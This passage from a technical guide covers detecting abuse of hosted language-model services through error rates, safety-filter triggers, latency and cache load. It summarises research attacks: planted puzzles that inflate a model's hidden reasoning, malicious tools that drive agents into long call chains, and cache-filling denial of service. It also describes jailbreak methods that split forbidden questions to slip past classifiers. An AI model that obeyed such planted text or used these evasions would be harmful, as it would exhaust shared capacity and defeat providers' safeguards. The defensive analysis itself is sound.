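Three signals remain when requests succeed: one source, many models, and trivial text repeated many times. Each has common innocent causes. A monitoring job sends "hi" every minute but usually to only one model, and a benchmark company may test dozens of models but sends thousands of different prompts. The scan sent a handful of texts to more than 73 endpoints, which gives a duplicate rate of over 99.9%.

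An honest sender can match all three signals. A company that resells access to many models through a single interface might check each one every few minutes with the same short prompt. But it would have an account and repeat these checks every day.

GreyNoise recommends alerts for rapid requests to multiple model endpoints and for the scanner's particular questions. The first alert will probably stay useful longer, because a scanner can easily change its questions but has to try many models to find out which ones are available. GreyNoise doesn't give a false positive rate for either alert, and one can't be measured from decoys because they have no legitimate users.

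Other decoys recorded similar traffic. Between February and June 2026, Zenity Labs, a security research group, counted roughly 60,000 simple requests, such as "hello" and "ping", from 235 addresses. One source sent "Hi" to all eight models on a decoy, 2,619 times each. Another sent "hello" to 31 models in about 23,000 requests while trying 40 different API keys, some of them default placeholders. An analyst would see the whole probe by grouping these requests by address, since grouping them by key would show 40 moderately busy senders averaging about 575 requests each. On a service that checks keys, most of these attempts would also have caused failed logins.

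Zenity Labs infers that a campaign was malicious partly from the volume of requests, but acknowledges that security researchers use the same techniques. GreyNoise concluded that another campaign against its decoys, with connections from 62 addresses, was probably the work of researchers or bug bounty hunters, who seek rewards for reporting flaws.

Careful probing can be much harder to detect. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes a traffic source that listed a server's models in a handful of requests before sending it a set of hacking tools. Many legitimate programs also request this list when they start, so neither the error rate nor the number of requests would have stood out.

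### Faults that look like attacks

A change of model can make every request from an honest customer fail. Anthropic's newer models reject some settings that older ones accept. For example, Claude 4.6 and later models don't allow prefilling, in which the customer writes the first words of the answer for the model to continue. If the benchmark company's test template uses prefilling and the company switches to one of these models, all 2,000 of its nightly prompts fail with the same error. At 20 prompts a minute on Bedrock, the test would exceed the threshold of Elastic's validation rule every minute for 100 minutes.

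An expired key can also cause many failed logins. A job that checks a chatbot every minute would fail 1,440 times a day until someone replaced the key. After an owner replaces a stolen key, failed logins may come from the thief's program or from jobs the owner forgot to update, since both will keep trying the old key.

Automatic retries then multiply the count. Anthropic's software library for customers retries after connection errors, rate limits and server failures, twice by default, so one failed operation can produce three failed requests. OpenAI warns customers to allow for such built-in retries before adding a retry loop of their own. The two multiply:

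requests per failed operation = attempts by the library × attempts by the customer's loop

With three attempts by the library and five by the loop, each failed operation produces 15 errors. Suppose a customer runs 10,000 operations in an hour and 200 of them fail on every attempt, while the rest succeed the first time:

| | Failures | Total | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 200 | 10,000 | 2% |
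| Requests | 3,000 | 12,800 | 23.4% |

The same fault looks almost twelve times as bad when measured in requests. Retries can also prolong a fault, because OpenAI counts unsuccessful requests towards its per-minute limits. If a customer may send 600 requests a minute, 200 operations that each fail three times use up the whole allowance, and the service then rejects the customer's other requests.

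Counting distinct failed operations removes the effect of retries, but the service must be able to recognise repeated attempts. Anthropic's request IDs don't help, because each response has a different one. A service could instead compute a short code from the contents of each request and count failures with the same API key and code, close together in time, as one operation. It doesn't need to keep the text to do this.

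A second count shows how widely the errors are spread. It is the number of different combinations of key, model and error message:

| Cause | Failed requests | Distinct failed operations | Combinations of key, model and message |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark company's change of model, without retries | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 |
| A rate limit, with 15 attempts per operation | 3,000 | 200 | 1 |
| A test of 40 stolen keys on one model | 40 | 40 | 40 |

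The key tester has by far the fewest failed requests but the most combinations. The raw count is still useful for managing capacity, since the servers have to handle all 3,000 rejected requests even if they come from the same 200 operations.

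## Safety-filter triggers and refusals

Many services log a request as successful even when a safety filter blocks the exchange or the model generates a refusal, so an analyst who watches only the error rate will miss these cases.

### Triggers, refusals and errors

A filter trigger comes from a classifier or rule that runs alongside the model. A refusal, in the strict sense, is text the model itself writes, such as "I can't help with that". An API error is a failed request. Log labels don't always follow these distinctions. For example, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* uses the label "refusal" for an answer that a filter stopped.

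| What happened | Anthropic's API | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| A filter stopped the exchange | Success (code 200), stop reason "refusal" | Google's Vertex AI: finish reason SAFETY. OpenAI: in some cases an error, cyber_policy |
| The model declined | Success, ordinary text | Vertex AI: finish reason STOP, ordinary text |
| The request failed validation | Error 400 | Usually an error in the 400s |

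The Google labels come from descriptions of Elastic's rules on detection.fyi, a public index of detection rules, and the OpenAI code comes from OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. A blocked question about malware can raise the error rate at OpenAI but leave it unchanged at Anthropic. Other software may also rename the event. For example, a testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) records Anthropic's "refusal" as "content_filter".

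Refusals written by the model are the hardest to count because they often have no label. Elastic has rules that look for phrases such as "unable to assist" and raise an alert after three such replies. These rules require the text of the answers, and they can easily raise false alarms. For example, a bank's chatbot instructed to discuss only banking will also decline harmless requests, such as those for recipes.

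A request can also trigger a filter and still get a normal answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes an option that passes a blocked request to another model. If that model answers, the response ends normally, and the trigger appears only in a marker in the response's content and a list of attempts. For about an hour afterwards, the service may send the rest of the conversation directly to the second model, so those requests produce no triggers.

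### Blocking an exchange and judging an account

If a safety filter wrongly blocks an exchange, an honest customer loses one answer and can ask again. A provider can also use an account's history of filter triggers to decide whether the customer is abusive, and a mistake in that decision can cut off a whole company.

OpenAI uses classifiers to sort GPT-5 requests by risk. An organization that repeatedly reaches the high-risk threshold gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the organization loses access to the model. For customers with zero data retention, the cybersecurity checks can also block individual requests. OpenAI accepts that these checks will occasionally flag legitimate security work. Its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* states that a notice of a check doesn't by itself mean the company has found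 a violation.

A history of filter triggers and refusals is useful only if it belongs to one person or program. OpenAI asks companies to send a safety identifier, a stable code for each of their users, so that OpenAI can block one user without blocking the rest. The code may be unreliable, like other fields the caller fills in.

Other providers weigh triggers differently. Microsoft, for example, considers how often its classifiers find harmful content, how severe it is and whether the behaviour seems intentional. It also gives Azure customers an abuse score from 0 to 1 for each of their users, along with the number and share of that user's requests that were abusive.

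On Bedrock, customers set up their own filters, called guardrails. These can detect prompt attacks, which are attempts to override the model's instructions. AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* describes a threat-detection service that reports an identity after a single prompt attack if the guardrail detected it with high confidence. AWS rates this finding as low severity, which seems right for one event. The service reports the attempt even if the customer has set the guardrail to detect attacks without blocking them.

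### A cheap check on everything, a costly one on a few

The reliability of a trigger depends on how the filter works, and some filters have two stages. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe one that Anthropic built against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. It covers requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and works as follows:

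1. As Claude processes an exchange, a simple formula reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token, and scores the exchange for harm. The formula is called a linear probe, which has nothing to do with probing for access.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, the answer goes out without further checks. About 5.5% of traffic scores above it.
3. For that 5.5%, a separate language model reads the prompt and the answer together and gives its own score.
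4. The system combines the scores, with a weight of 55% on the first and 45% on the second, and stops the exchange if the result is too high. This happens to about 0.05% of all traffic.

An earlier paper, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, gives the cost of such a design:

cost = cost of first check + share escalated × cost of second check

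An intermediate version used a small language model for the first check, which needed about a third as much compute as the second, and escalated about 10% of traffic. It therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second check on everything. The final version's linear probe adds almost no compute because Claude computes the activations anyway, so that version uses only about 0.055 times the compute of running the second check on everything.

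Anthropic published its first system of this kind in 2025, with one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Cunningham and colleagues also tested their own version of that design, which appears in the middle column:

| | 2025 system, as first reported | 2025 design, retested | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 0.38 percentage points more | 0.073% of traffic | 0.050% of traffic |
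| Added computation | 23.7% | Not given | About 1% |
| Computation relative to the retested design | Not given | 100 | 3.5 |
| Robustness | Jailbreak success fell from 86% to 4.4% | 13 serious flaws in 695,000 attempts | 1 serious flaw in 198,000 attempts |

An attack counts as a serious flaw here if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight questions against the 2026 system in about 1,700 hours of trying.

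The saving in computation is clear, but the other improvements are less certain. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the drop is only about a third compared with the retested design. Even if the 2026 system were no more robust than that design, so that 198,000 attempts would be expected to reveal 3.7 serious flaws, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

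Anthropic calls the 0.05% figure a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that were refused, and some of those refused could be real attacks. The false positive rate is therefore at most about 0.05%.

Second-stage triggers are more useful than first-stage triggers for judging accounts. Out of a million exchanges, the first check escalates about 55,000 and the system stops about 500. If 100 of the million are real attacks and the system stops them all, precision is 100 ÷ 55,000, or 0.2%, for escalations and 100 ÷ 500, or 20%, for final blocks. Anthropic can tolerate so many false alarms at the first stage because each one uses only some computation.

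First-stage scores are still somewhat useful as background. An account that sends 1,000 requests would typically have about 55 escalations, so 300 would be unusual. But the subject of the requests may explain the difference. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a chemistry teacher could easily have a high count.

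If an attack gets past the first stage, the second stage never examines it, so neither produces a trigger. According to the earlier paper, this design gives attackers a weaker model to target.

### Why busy accounts collect triggers

Suppose a filter has a false positive rate of 0.1% per request. An honest account that sends 10,000 requests can expect 10 triggers, and one that sends 20 can expect 0.02. For n requests and a false positive rate p,

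chance of more than one trigger = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

| Honest requests | Expected triggers | Chance of more than one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.02% |
| 200 | 0.2 | 1.7% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 59% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.95% |

Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Violations by a Single User* (2024) triggers an alert when a user has more than one guardrail violation on the same model and cloud account. Its full title includes "over a session", but the query doesn't identify sessions. The rule runs on the same schedule as Elastic's other Bedrock rules, so it counts violations over 60 minutes. A chatbot company whose program sends 2,000 requests an hour under one identity would have a 59% chance of an alert in any given hour, and would almost certainly have one within a day.

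Elastic gives the rule medium severity, with a risk score of 47, and lists the same causes of false positives as for its rule on denied models. The list omits high request volume, which is probably the most common cause for a large customer. The rule makes more sense for employees who each type a few dozen questions a day.

Another rule, Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Policy Violations Within a Single Blocked Request* (2024), detects a blocked request that matched more than one policy. Such requests are rarer, but one is enough to trigger an alert, so false alerts are still more likely for accounts that send many requests. If one legitimate request in 10,000 matched two policies, an account sending 10,000 requests would have a 63% chance of at least one match. Elastic gives this rule a risk score of only 21.

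The calculation assumes that triggers are independent, but they often aren't. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a developer reports that a filter blocked a harmless French instruction as sexual content. The instruction told a chatbot to ask new users whether they preferred formal or informal address. If a template contains such a sentence, every request that uses the template may trigger the filter.

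Conversations cause the same problem. Anthropic warns that after a filter stops an exchange, further requests keep triggering it until the customer removes the offending turn. The coding agent resends its conversation with each of its 40 calls, so one offending phrase at the start could produce 40 triggers. If the agent used Anthropic's option to switch models, the same phrase might produce only one trigger. Counting conversations with at least one trigger would give a fairer comparison.

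### Dividing by volume

The trigger rate is

trigger rate = triggers ÷ requests

It removes the penalty for being busy, but creates other errors. The table again assumes a false positive rate of 0.1%:

| Account | Requests | Triggers | More than one? | Trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest chatbot company | 10,000 | 10 | Yes | 0.1% |
| Honest newcomer with one unlucky prompt | 20 | 1 | No | 5% |
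| Person rewording a blocked request | 20 | 12 | Yes | 60% |
| Chatbot company with that person as a user | 10,020 | 22 | Yes | 0.22% |
| Larger chatbot company with that person as a user | 1,000,020 | 1,012 | Yes | 0.1% |

A single prompt makes the honest newcomer's trigger rate 50 times the chatbot company's. Among 100,000 honest accounts that each send 20 requests, about 2,000 would have at least one trigger, and so a rate of 5% or more. Requiring a minimum number of triggers, such as three, would exclude almost all of them.

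In the last two rows, other people's harmless requests dilute the 12 deliberate attempts. One way to look for them is to compare the number of triggers with the number expected from honest traffic:

excess in standard deviations = (triggers − n × p) ÷ √(n × p)

The excess is 3.8 for the smaller chatbot company, which is worth investigating, and 0.4 for the larger one, which is indistinguishable from chance. A provider can find the person only by keeping a separate count for each user, so safety identifiers matter for this metric.

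The expected rate also depends on the kind of trigger. Anthropic sorts its filter's refusals into categories. To discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, it charges for some requests that the filter blocks before the model writes anything. As of September 2026, it charged only for blocks in the categories where it measured few false positives: biology, help with building competing models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. It didn't charge for blocks in cybersecurity or its general category. A biology trigger is therefore probably stronger evidence of an attack than a cybersecurity trigger, although Anthropic hasn't published the false-positive rates.

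### Whom the signal finds

Someone who keeps rewording a blocked request triggers the filter repeatedly in one category within a short time, which a simple count will detect. But OpenAI advises users who think their blocked request is allowed to try again with a narrower scope and less detail. An honest user who follows this advice may well trigger the filter two or three times, and Elastic's rule would flag them on the second. An honest user is much less likely to send hundreds of variations, as in best-of-N jailbreaking. For cases in between, an analyst can read the requests to check whether the user removed the dangerous detail or only disguised it.

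Filter triggers alone may not distinguish an honest safety tester from an attacker. The people Anthropic invited to attack its classifiers were trying to get forbidden answers, so their trigger rates would not have revealed their motives. Elastic tells analysts to check whether a flagged user is testing a new model or an updated policy. OpenAI has approval programmes for work in biology and cybersecurity. Analysts can use a record of approval to explain triggers that they couldn't explain from the logs alone, provided the approved person still controls the account.

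A novelist writing a violent chapter might send 30 requests in an evening and trigger a violence filter four times. Elastic's rule on multiple violations would flag this. A scene with both threats and insults might also match two policies in one request. Elastic's rule *Unusual High Confidence Content Filter Blocks Detected* covers violence, insults, sexual content and prompt attacks together, so it doesn't distinguish the novelist from someone trying to break the safeguards. Counting prompt attacks separately would help, because a violent scene rarely contains instructions for the model to ignore its rules.

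The harvester asks harmless questions, so most safety filters trigger on it only by mistake, at the same rate as for honest customers. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its 25,000 daily requests would produce about 25 triggers spread over 1,000 accounts. The exceptions are filters meant to recognise copying, such as Anthropic's October 2026 classifier against extraction. Anthropic's category for extracting reasoning could also catch a harvester who asks the model to write out its full thinking. But honest developers often include a "reasoning" field in the format they request, which Anthropic lists as a common cause of these triggers.

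Some attackers can reach a harmful goal through requests that are each acceptable. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks that scatter a forbidden question across a long prompt in harmless-looking pieces. These are easier to detect when a filter checks the prompt and answer together, because the model often has to reassemble the pieces in its answer. But if a person asks about the pieces in separate conversations and combines the answers elsewhere, no single exchange contains enough for the filter to flag.

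### What zero triggers shows

An account may have no triggers because no filter was running. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Invocations without Guardrails Detected by a Single User* flags users who make more than five calls without a guardrail. Elastic also has a rule for Vertex AI, where callers can turn off blocking for particular kinds of harm. An earlier guardrail may also have been deleted, which Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Deleted or Weakened* covers.

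If the filter was running, a count of zero triggers is stronger evidence of a low trigger rate when the account has made more requests. An account whose requests trigger the filter 10% of the time, 100 times the honest rate in the example, still has a 12% chance of no triggers in 20 requests. Zero triggers in 10,000 requests rules out a high trigger rate, but even an honest account would have only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of that result at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The account may do one narrow, harmless job, or its triggers may not be reaching the log.

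Even a reliable count of zero triggers is evidence only about what the filter checks for. For example, zero triggers on a filter for weapons questions would not rule out stolen keys, extraction or runaway costs.

### When the filter changes

A provider can change a filter at any time, which changes trigger counts even for customers whose behavior stays the same. If a provider replaced a filter that wrongly blocked 0.38% of requests with one that wrongly blocked 0.05%, a customer sending 10,000 harmless requests a month would go from about 38 triggers to about five. An analyst who didn't know about the update might conclude that the customer had stopped misusing the service.

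In June 2026, Anthropic listed four named categories of refusal, and it later added a fifth for general harms. An account's first triggers in the fifth category may therefore reflect the new label rather than new behaviour. The meaning of "refusal" has also varied across Anthropic's guides. One from June applied the label to refusals written by the model as well as to filter blocks.

Even customers can find it hard to explain a sudden change in refusals or filter triggers. In April 2026, Microsoft employee Xinyu He reported that a model on Azure had started to refuse even the message "hi", although neither the code nor the instructions had changed. According to AWS re:Post, Amazon's help forum, a rise in guardrail interventions may come from jailbreak attempts, but customers should also check whether the guardrail works correctly.

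An analyst who records the filter's version with every trigger can start a new baseline after each update. If the version is unknown, the analyst can compare the account with others on the same day, since an update usually affects many customers at once. The benchmark company's traffic is especially useful because its prompts stay the same, so a jump from 3 to 20 triggers a night probably comes from a change in the filter or the model.

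## Latency, queues and hardware load

A client can slow a service for everyone without triggering a filter or causing an error, for example by sending a few harmless questions that take the model a very long time to answer. Queue and memory records can show the extra load, but usually only whoever runs the servers has them.

### How a model server works

vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, handles a request as follows:

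1. The request joins a queue.
2. When there is room, the model reads the whole prompt. Engineers call this stage prefill.
3. The model writes the answer one token at a time. Engineers call this stage decoding.
4. When the answer ends, the server frees the memory that the request was using.

For every token it reads or writes, the model computes numbers that it reuses for each later token. The server keeps them in the key-value cache, a working memory on the graphics processors (GPUs). A request takes up more of the cache with every token and holds that space until the answer ends. If the cache fills up, vLLM can preempt a running request, which means putting it back in the queue, and the request later has to go through prefill again.

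A server processes many requests at once in a batch. With continuous batching, a waiting request can start as soon as any running one finishes, instead of waiting for the whole batch.

vLLM's *Production Metrics* lists the measurements that the program makes available. The most relevant here are:

| Metric | Definition | Stage it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | Time from a request's arrival to the first token of the answer | Waiting and reading |
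| Time per output token | Average time between one token of the answer and the next | Writing |
| Queue length | Number of requests waiting to run | Waiting |
| Cache occupancy | Share of the key-value cache in use | Reading and writing |
| Processor use | Calculations done, as a share of the most the GPU could do | Mostly reading |

vLLM's only measure of GPU use is an estimate of the number of calculations performed, which the operator must turn on. This estimate can be low even when the server is overloaded, because a GPU generating text spends much of its time reading the key-value cache from memory.

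vLLM also records how long each request spent waiting, reading and writing, as vLLM's *Metrics* explains. If a request took ten seconds to produce its first token and spent nine of them in the queue, the server was probably overloaded. If it spent nine seconds reading, the prompt was probably very long. With a reasoning model, the first token usually belongs to hidden reasoning, so the user may wait much longer than this metric suggests.

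### Little's law

The earlier formula for simultaneous requests, arrival rate × average duration, is Little's law. It holds over the long run if the server keeps up with arrivals. If 10 requests arrive each second and each lasts 2 seconds, 20 are in progress on average. If 5% of the requests instead last 100 seconds, the average duration rises to 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 100 = 6.9 seconds, so 69 are in progress, although the request rate is the same.

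The long requests take up even more of the cache. If every prompt has 300 tokens and the model writes 50 tokens a second, a two-second request holds 350 tokens on average and a 100-second request holds 2,800:

| | Short requests | Long requests |
|---|---|---|
| Share of arrivals | 95% | 5% |
| In progress | 19 (28%) | 50 (72%) |
| Tokens in the cache | 6,650 (5%) | 140,000 (95%) |

If each request takes 6.9 seconds and the server can run only 60 at once, it finishes 60 ÷ 6.9 = 8.7 requests a second. With 10 arriving each second, the queue grows by 1.3 requests a second. After ten minutes, about 780 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait about 90 seconds before the model starts processing it.

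### Attacks that make the model write more

In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that lengthens a model's hidden reasoning. They planted an unrelated puzzle in a document that the model would read to answer an honest user's question. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, OpenAI's o1 went from an average of about 160 reasoning tokens to 7,440, or 46 times as many. The visible answers grew only from about 30 tokens to 40 and were all still correct, so users had little reason to notice.

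Coding agents were also vulnerable. When the agent's instruction file contained the puzzle, reasoning rose 2.8-fold in Claude Code, 4.3-fold in Codex and 12.7-fold in OpenCode. Newer models were no more resistant. Under attack, Claude Fable 5 used 2.3 times as many reasoning tokens as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although this could partly be because newer models reason more in general.

The attack on o1 would show up in the ratio of reasoning tokens to visible tokens, which rose from about 5 to almost 190. But some legitimate questions also need long reasoning. The attack prompts in *ReasoningBomb* (2026) drew 19,263 reasoning tokens on average, compared with 12,338 for problems from a 2024 mathematics competition and 1,222 for a set of simple factual questions.

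A small server can fail at a very low request rate if each answer is long enough. In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sent 10 prompts a minute, designed to produce long answers, to a small model on four consumer GPUs. Each prompt kept the server busy for about four minutes, so by Little's law about 40 should have been in progress at once. But the load also slowed the server, so requests took longer and more of them were in progress. After the 80th prompt, the server ran out of memory and many requests failed.

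Limiting answers to 256 tokens did not prevent the slowdown, but limiting them to 128 did. Li and colleagues conclude that length limits are a poor defence, because any limit strict enough to work would make the service useless. However, ten 256-token answers a minute come to only about 43 tokens a second, and a modern data-centre server can generate thousands, so a reasonable limit might well protect a stronger machine.

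On a larger server, Li and colleagues tried two other defences. A detector for repeated phrases failed after several tens of prompts, because the long answers weren't simply repetitive. They kept the service running with a scheduler that gave each request a fixed allowance, such as 1,024 tokens, before sending it to the back of the queue. But the scheduler also slowed legitimate requests for long answers, and it would still be vulnerable to several attackers at once.

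### Attacks on shared scheduling

Continuous batching protects other users from long answers, but only while the cache has room. In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested an existing attack that makes answers as long as possible. Even when attack requests made up 50–75% of all requests to a vLLM server, other users' time to first token rose by only 3–5.7%, and their time per output token by about 7%.

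They then designed an attack that keeps the cache almost full. By default, vLLM admits requests in order of arrival. If the first request in the queue needs more cache than is free, it holds up everyone behind it, including people whose requests would fit. These are the average results for simulated honest users of one model, Qwen3-8B, on a single GPU:

| Attack | Attack requests | Attacker's cost | Time to first token | Time per output token | Preemptions |
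|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | None | 0.15 s | 35 ms | 0 |
| Engorgio, which lengthens answers | 4,613 | $1.18 | 0.12 s | 48 ms | 0 |
| LoopLLM, which lengthens answers | 295 | $0.80 | 1.80 s | 114 ms | 1,104 |
| Cache-filling, with ordinary text | 180 | $0.75 | 11.05 s | 194 ms | 618 |

The attack with the most requests and the highest cost did the least harm. On another model, Gemma 3 12B, the cache-filling attack raised the average time to first token from 0.13 to 97.83 seconds, a 742-fold increase.

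Wang and colleagues report mixed results for the older attacks, though they call these attacks largely ineffective. Against a small DeepSeek model, an older attack that lengthens reasoning raised the time to first token from 0.08 to 13.29 seconds, while cache-filling with ordinary text raised it only to 5.31 seconds. Long answers can evidently fill a cache even when the attacker ignores the server's state.

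An operator who watches only the 99th percentile of latency can miss the worst delays. When LoopLLM attacked the DeepSeek model, the 99th percentile of time to first token was 0.56 seconds, but the average was 1.07 seconds because fewer than 1% of requests had very long waits.

The experiments used vLLM's default settings, under which customers share one cache with no individual limits. A provider with such limits, or with a scheduler that lets small requests go first, would be less vulnerable. More hardware also helped, and the attack no longer worked with eight GPUs.

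AI agents can hold the cache for longer because they make many calls to complete one task. Some of these calls go to tools, which are outside programs that provide data or carry out actions. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a malicious tool whose replies led the agent to make a long series of wordy calls before the tool returned the correct result. With Llama 3.3 70B, average output on one set of tasks rose from 260 to 81,830 tokens.

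Peak cache occupancy, typically below 1%, rose to 35–74% across six models on a server with eight data-centre GPUs. The speed of a legitimate workload on the same server fell by about half, for example from 3,594 to 1,672 tokens a second with Llama. A version of OverThink, which lengthens only one reply, hardly affected the legitimate workload.

The agents usually still completed their tasks, so checking the final answer would not have exposed the attack. Safety models that read the whole exchange flagged fewer than 3% of cases, probably because they check for harmful content and there was none. Limits on tokens and tool calls capped resource use, but the attack tended to use up whatever the limit allowed. Zhou and colleagues ran these tests in a simulator with simple tasks, so the effect on commercial agents could differ.

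### Unbounded consumption and Elastic's rule

OWASP's 2025 category of "unbounded consumption" covers applications that allow "excessive and uncontrolled inferences" (runs of the model). Its examples include floods of inputs of varying length, inputs too long for the model, and unusually demanding questions. OWASP recommends limiting input size and queued work, setting timeouts, and designing the service so that part of it keeps running under heavy load.

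These examples affect load metrics differently. A flood raises the arrival rate and queue length, while a demanding question raises request duration and cache occupancy, perhaps without causing a queue. An input that is too long may affect none of these metrics, because many services reject it before it reaches the model.

OWASP (2026) updated its LLM Top 10 in August, drawing on thousands of security incidents, and moved unbounded consumption from tenth place to sixth. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a summary by the security company Invicti, the entry now focuses on reasoning models and on requests that cost the victim far more than the attacker. The experiments above support that change.

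Elastic's denial-of-service rule for Azure is still designed for the older kind of attack, with thresholds of ten chat requests a minute and an average length of 5,000. A client that sends a few short questions requiring very long answers would probably meet neither condition. The ThinkTrap prompts, sent at exactly ten a minute, would just meet the first condition, but at only 20 tokens long they would fall far short of the second.

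The rule could miss even a client that sends long requests, because it averages request length over everyone who uses the resource. If the client sends four requests of length 60,000 in a minute and other users send 96 of length 500, the average is 2,880.

The rule doesn't test the length of the answer or the time it took. Elastic's model-theft rule for Azure already uses a response-length field, so a similar test should be easy to add here, though the field may not include hidden reasoning. Elastic lists system errors and legitimate surges in business as possible false positives. Both are plausible, and the rule's output does little to help an analyst recognise them, because it contains only a time, a resource, a count and an average length.

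### Why harm is easier to see than its cause

If users wait 90 seconds for a first token, the service has a problem whatever the reason. But several events can produce the same delay:

| Cause | Total arrivals | Tokens per answer | In progress on each working server | Time to first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's popular launch | Up | Same | Up | Up |
| One of four servers fails | Same | Same | Up | Up |
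| A software fault stops answers from ending | Same | Up | Up | Up |
| The costly client | Same | Up | Up | Up |

The last two columns measure the harm and are the same in every row. Request arrivals distinguish the launch from the other cases, and a count of working servers would reveal the server failure. Even with both metrics, the client sending compute-heavy requests and the software fault look alike. The differences between cases also shrink as the overload continues, because programs retry requests that time out, which raises arrivals in every case.

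Finish reasons don't reliably distinguish attacks from faults either. Many answers will run to the length limit if a fault stops them from ending or an attack provokes endless text, and a legitimate test can have the same effect. In a sample from vLLM's documentation, 131 of 132 requests ended at the limit, probably because somebody was running a test with fixed-length answers.

vLLM can also report whether requests are waiting because the server is full or because of a temporary constraint, such as a data transfer. This can rule out some technical faults, but it doesn't explain why a server is full. The operator's own records may be more useful. If the delay began a minute after a software update, the update is the first thing to check.

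### Attributing load to accounts

Dividing load by account helps an operator distinguish a software fault, which usually lengthens answers for many accounts, from a single heavy client, which lengthens only its own. vLLM labels its metrics by model rather than by customer, and it groups request times into ranges, such as the number of requests that took under 0.1 seconds. To find out who used the capacity, an operator has to record the account with each request's tokens and times.

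The simplest method is to add up how long each account's requests ran. This is a rough measure of compute time, because requests in the same batch share the processors but can need very different amounts of memory. A second measure takes memory into account:

cache use = average tokens held × seconds held

The table applies both measures to the hour of traffic used earlier to compare request and token counts. It adds a client that sends 20 short questions and gets a 30,000-token answer to each. The model again generates 50 tokens a second, and the table excludes the time it takes to read prompts.

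| Account | Requests | Running time | Cache use (million token-seconds) | Share of cache use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark company | 2,000 | 4,000 s | 1.2 | 0.6% |
| The coding agent | 40 | 480 s | 19.3 | 9% |
| The harvester, all 1,000 accounts | 1,000 | 18,000 s | 13.5 | 6% |
| The costly client | 20 | 12,000 s | 182.4 | 84% |

The cache-heavy client sends fewer than 1% of the requests but accounts for 84% of the cache use. At the invented prices used earlier, it pays about $6, less than the harvester's $9.60, although it uses the cache 13.5 times as much. When an answer is much longer than its prompt, doubling the answer's length doubles its price but roughly quadruples its cache use, because the request holds twice as many tokens on average for twice as long.

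The harvester is hard to spot by this method, because each of its accounts runs one request for 18 seconds in the hour.

A large share isn't proof of an attack, since honest customers have hard problems too, and an account that makes up 84% of the load on a mostly idle server harms nobody. The share matters more if other users' delays rise when the account's requests run and fall when they stop. Even then, the account may belong to a victim. In the OverThink and malicious-tool experiments, the long answers would be recorded under the account of the honest customer whose agent read the planted text. Such a customer needs a warning, since suspending the account would add to the harm from the attack.

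Attribution also lets an operator limit harm without deciding who is malicious. Wang and colleagues suggest a quota on each customer's share of the cache, so that no single customer can fill it. A per-account quota would only slow an attacker who uses several accounts, so the quota has to apply to the customer behind them, if the provider can identify that customer. Any quota will also inconvenience some people with long documents.

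### What batching, caching and automatic scaling hide

Batching can hide an attack until the cache is nearly full. In the experiment where long-answer requests made up 50–75% of traffic, the time to first token barely changed, so an operator watching only that metric would have thought the server was healthy. Cache occupancy gives an earlier warning, while preemptions start only after the cache has run out of space.

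Prefix caching lets the server reuse its work when a new prompt starts with the same text as an earlier one, so token counts are a poor measure of how much work the server does. A client that sends 40 unrelated documents of 40,000 tokens each has the same input total as the coding agent, but if the agent's repeated text is perfectly cached, the server has to process about 27 times as many tokens for the documents. vLLM's metrics show this difference because they count cached prompt tokens separately and record how many prompt tokens the server had to compute for each request.

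An attack can also slow down honest customers who rely on cached prompts. When running requests need more memory, the server discards cached prompts, and the model has to process them again in full the next time they are sent. Those customers' prompt-processing times then rise, although their requests haven't changed.

Automatic scaling, in which the service starts more servers as load rises, can make the metrics look normal while costs climb. Suppose each server can run 25 requests at once, and one server is running 20. If long requests raise the number in progress to 69, the service starts two more servers, and each of the three runs 23. No requests wait, and the load on each server has risen only slightly, but the operator is paying for three servers instead of one.

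The number of requests completed per server-hour would reveal an attack that makes each request use more server time. If traffic stays at 10 requests a second while the service grows from one server to three, the number falls from 36,000 to 12,000. If a popular launch tripled ordinary traffic, the number would stay at about 36,000, because the extra servers would be answering extra requests.

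## Identity, network and links between accounts

A quota on cache use limits a heavy customer only if the provider knows which accounts belong to that customer. The provider can rarely tell this from prompts or server load. It gets better evidence from the network each request came through, the software that sent it, and how the account's owner signed up and pays.

### What each signal identifies

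The source address is the internet address from which a request reaches the service. It identifies a network connection, such as a home router, an office gateway or a rented server, which thousands of people can share. It may not show where the sender is, because a residential proxy passes traffic through other people's home connections. According to the US Internal Revenue Service notice *Authorities dismantle global malicious proxy service that deployed malware* (2026), the proxy service SocksEscort infected home and small-business routers with malware for this purpose. A provider that blocked those routers' addresses would also have blocked their owners.

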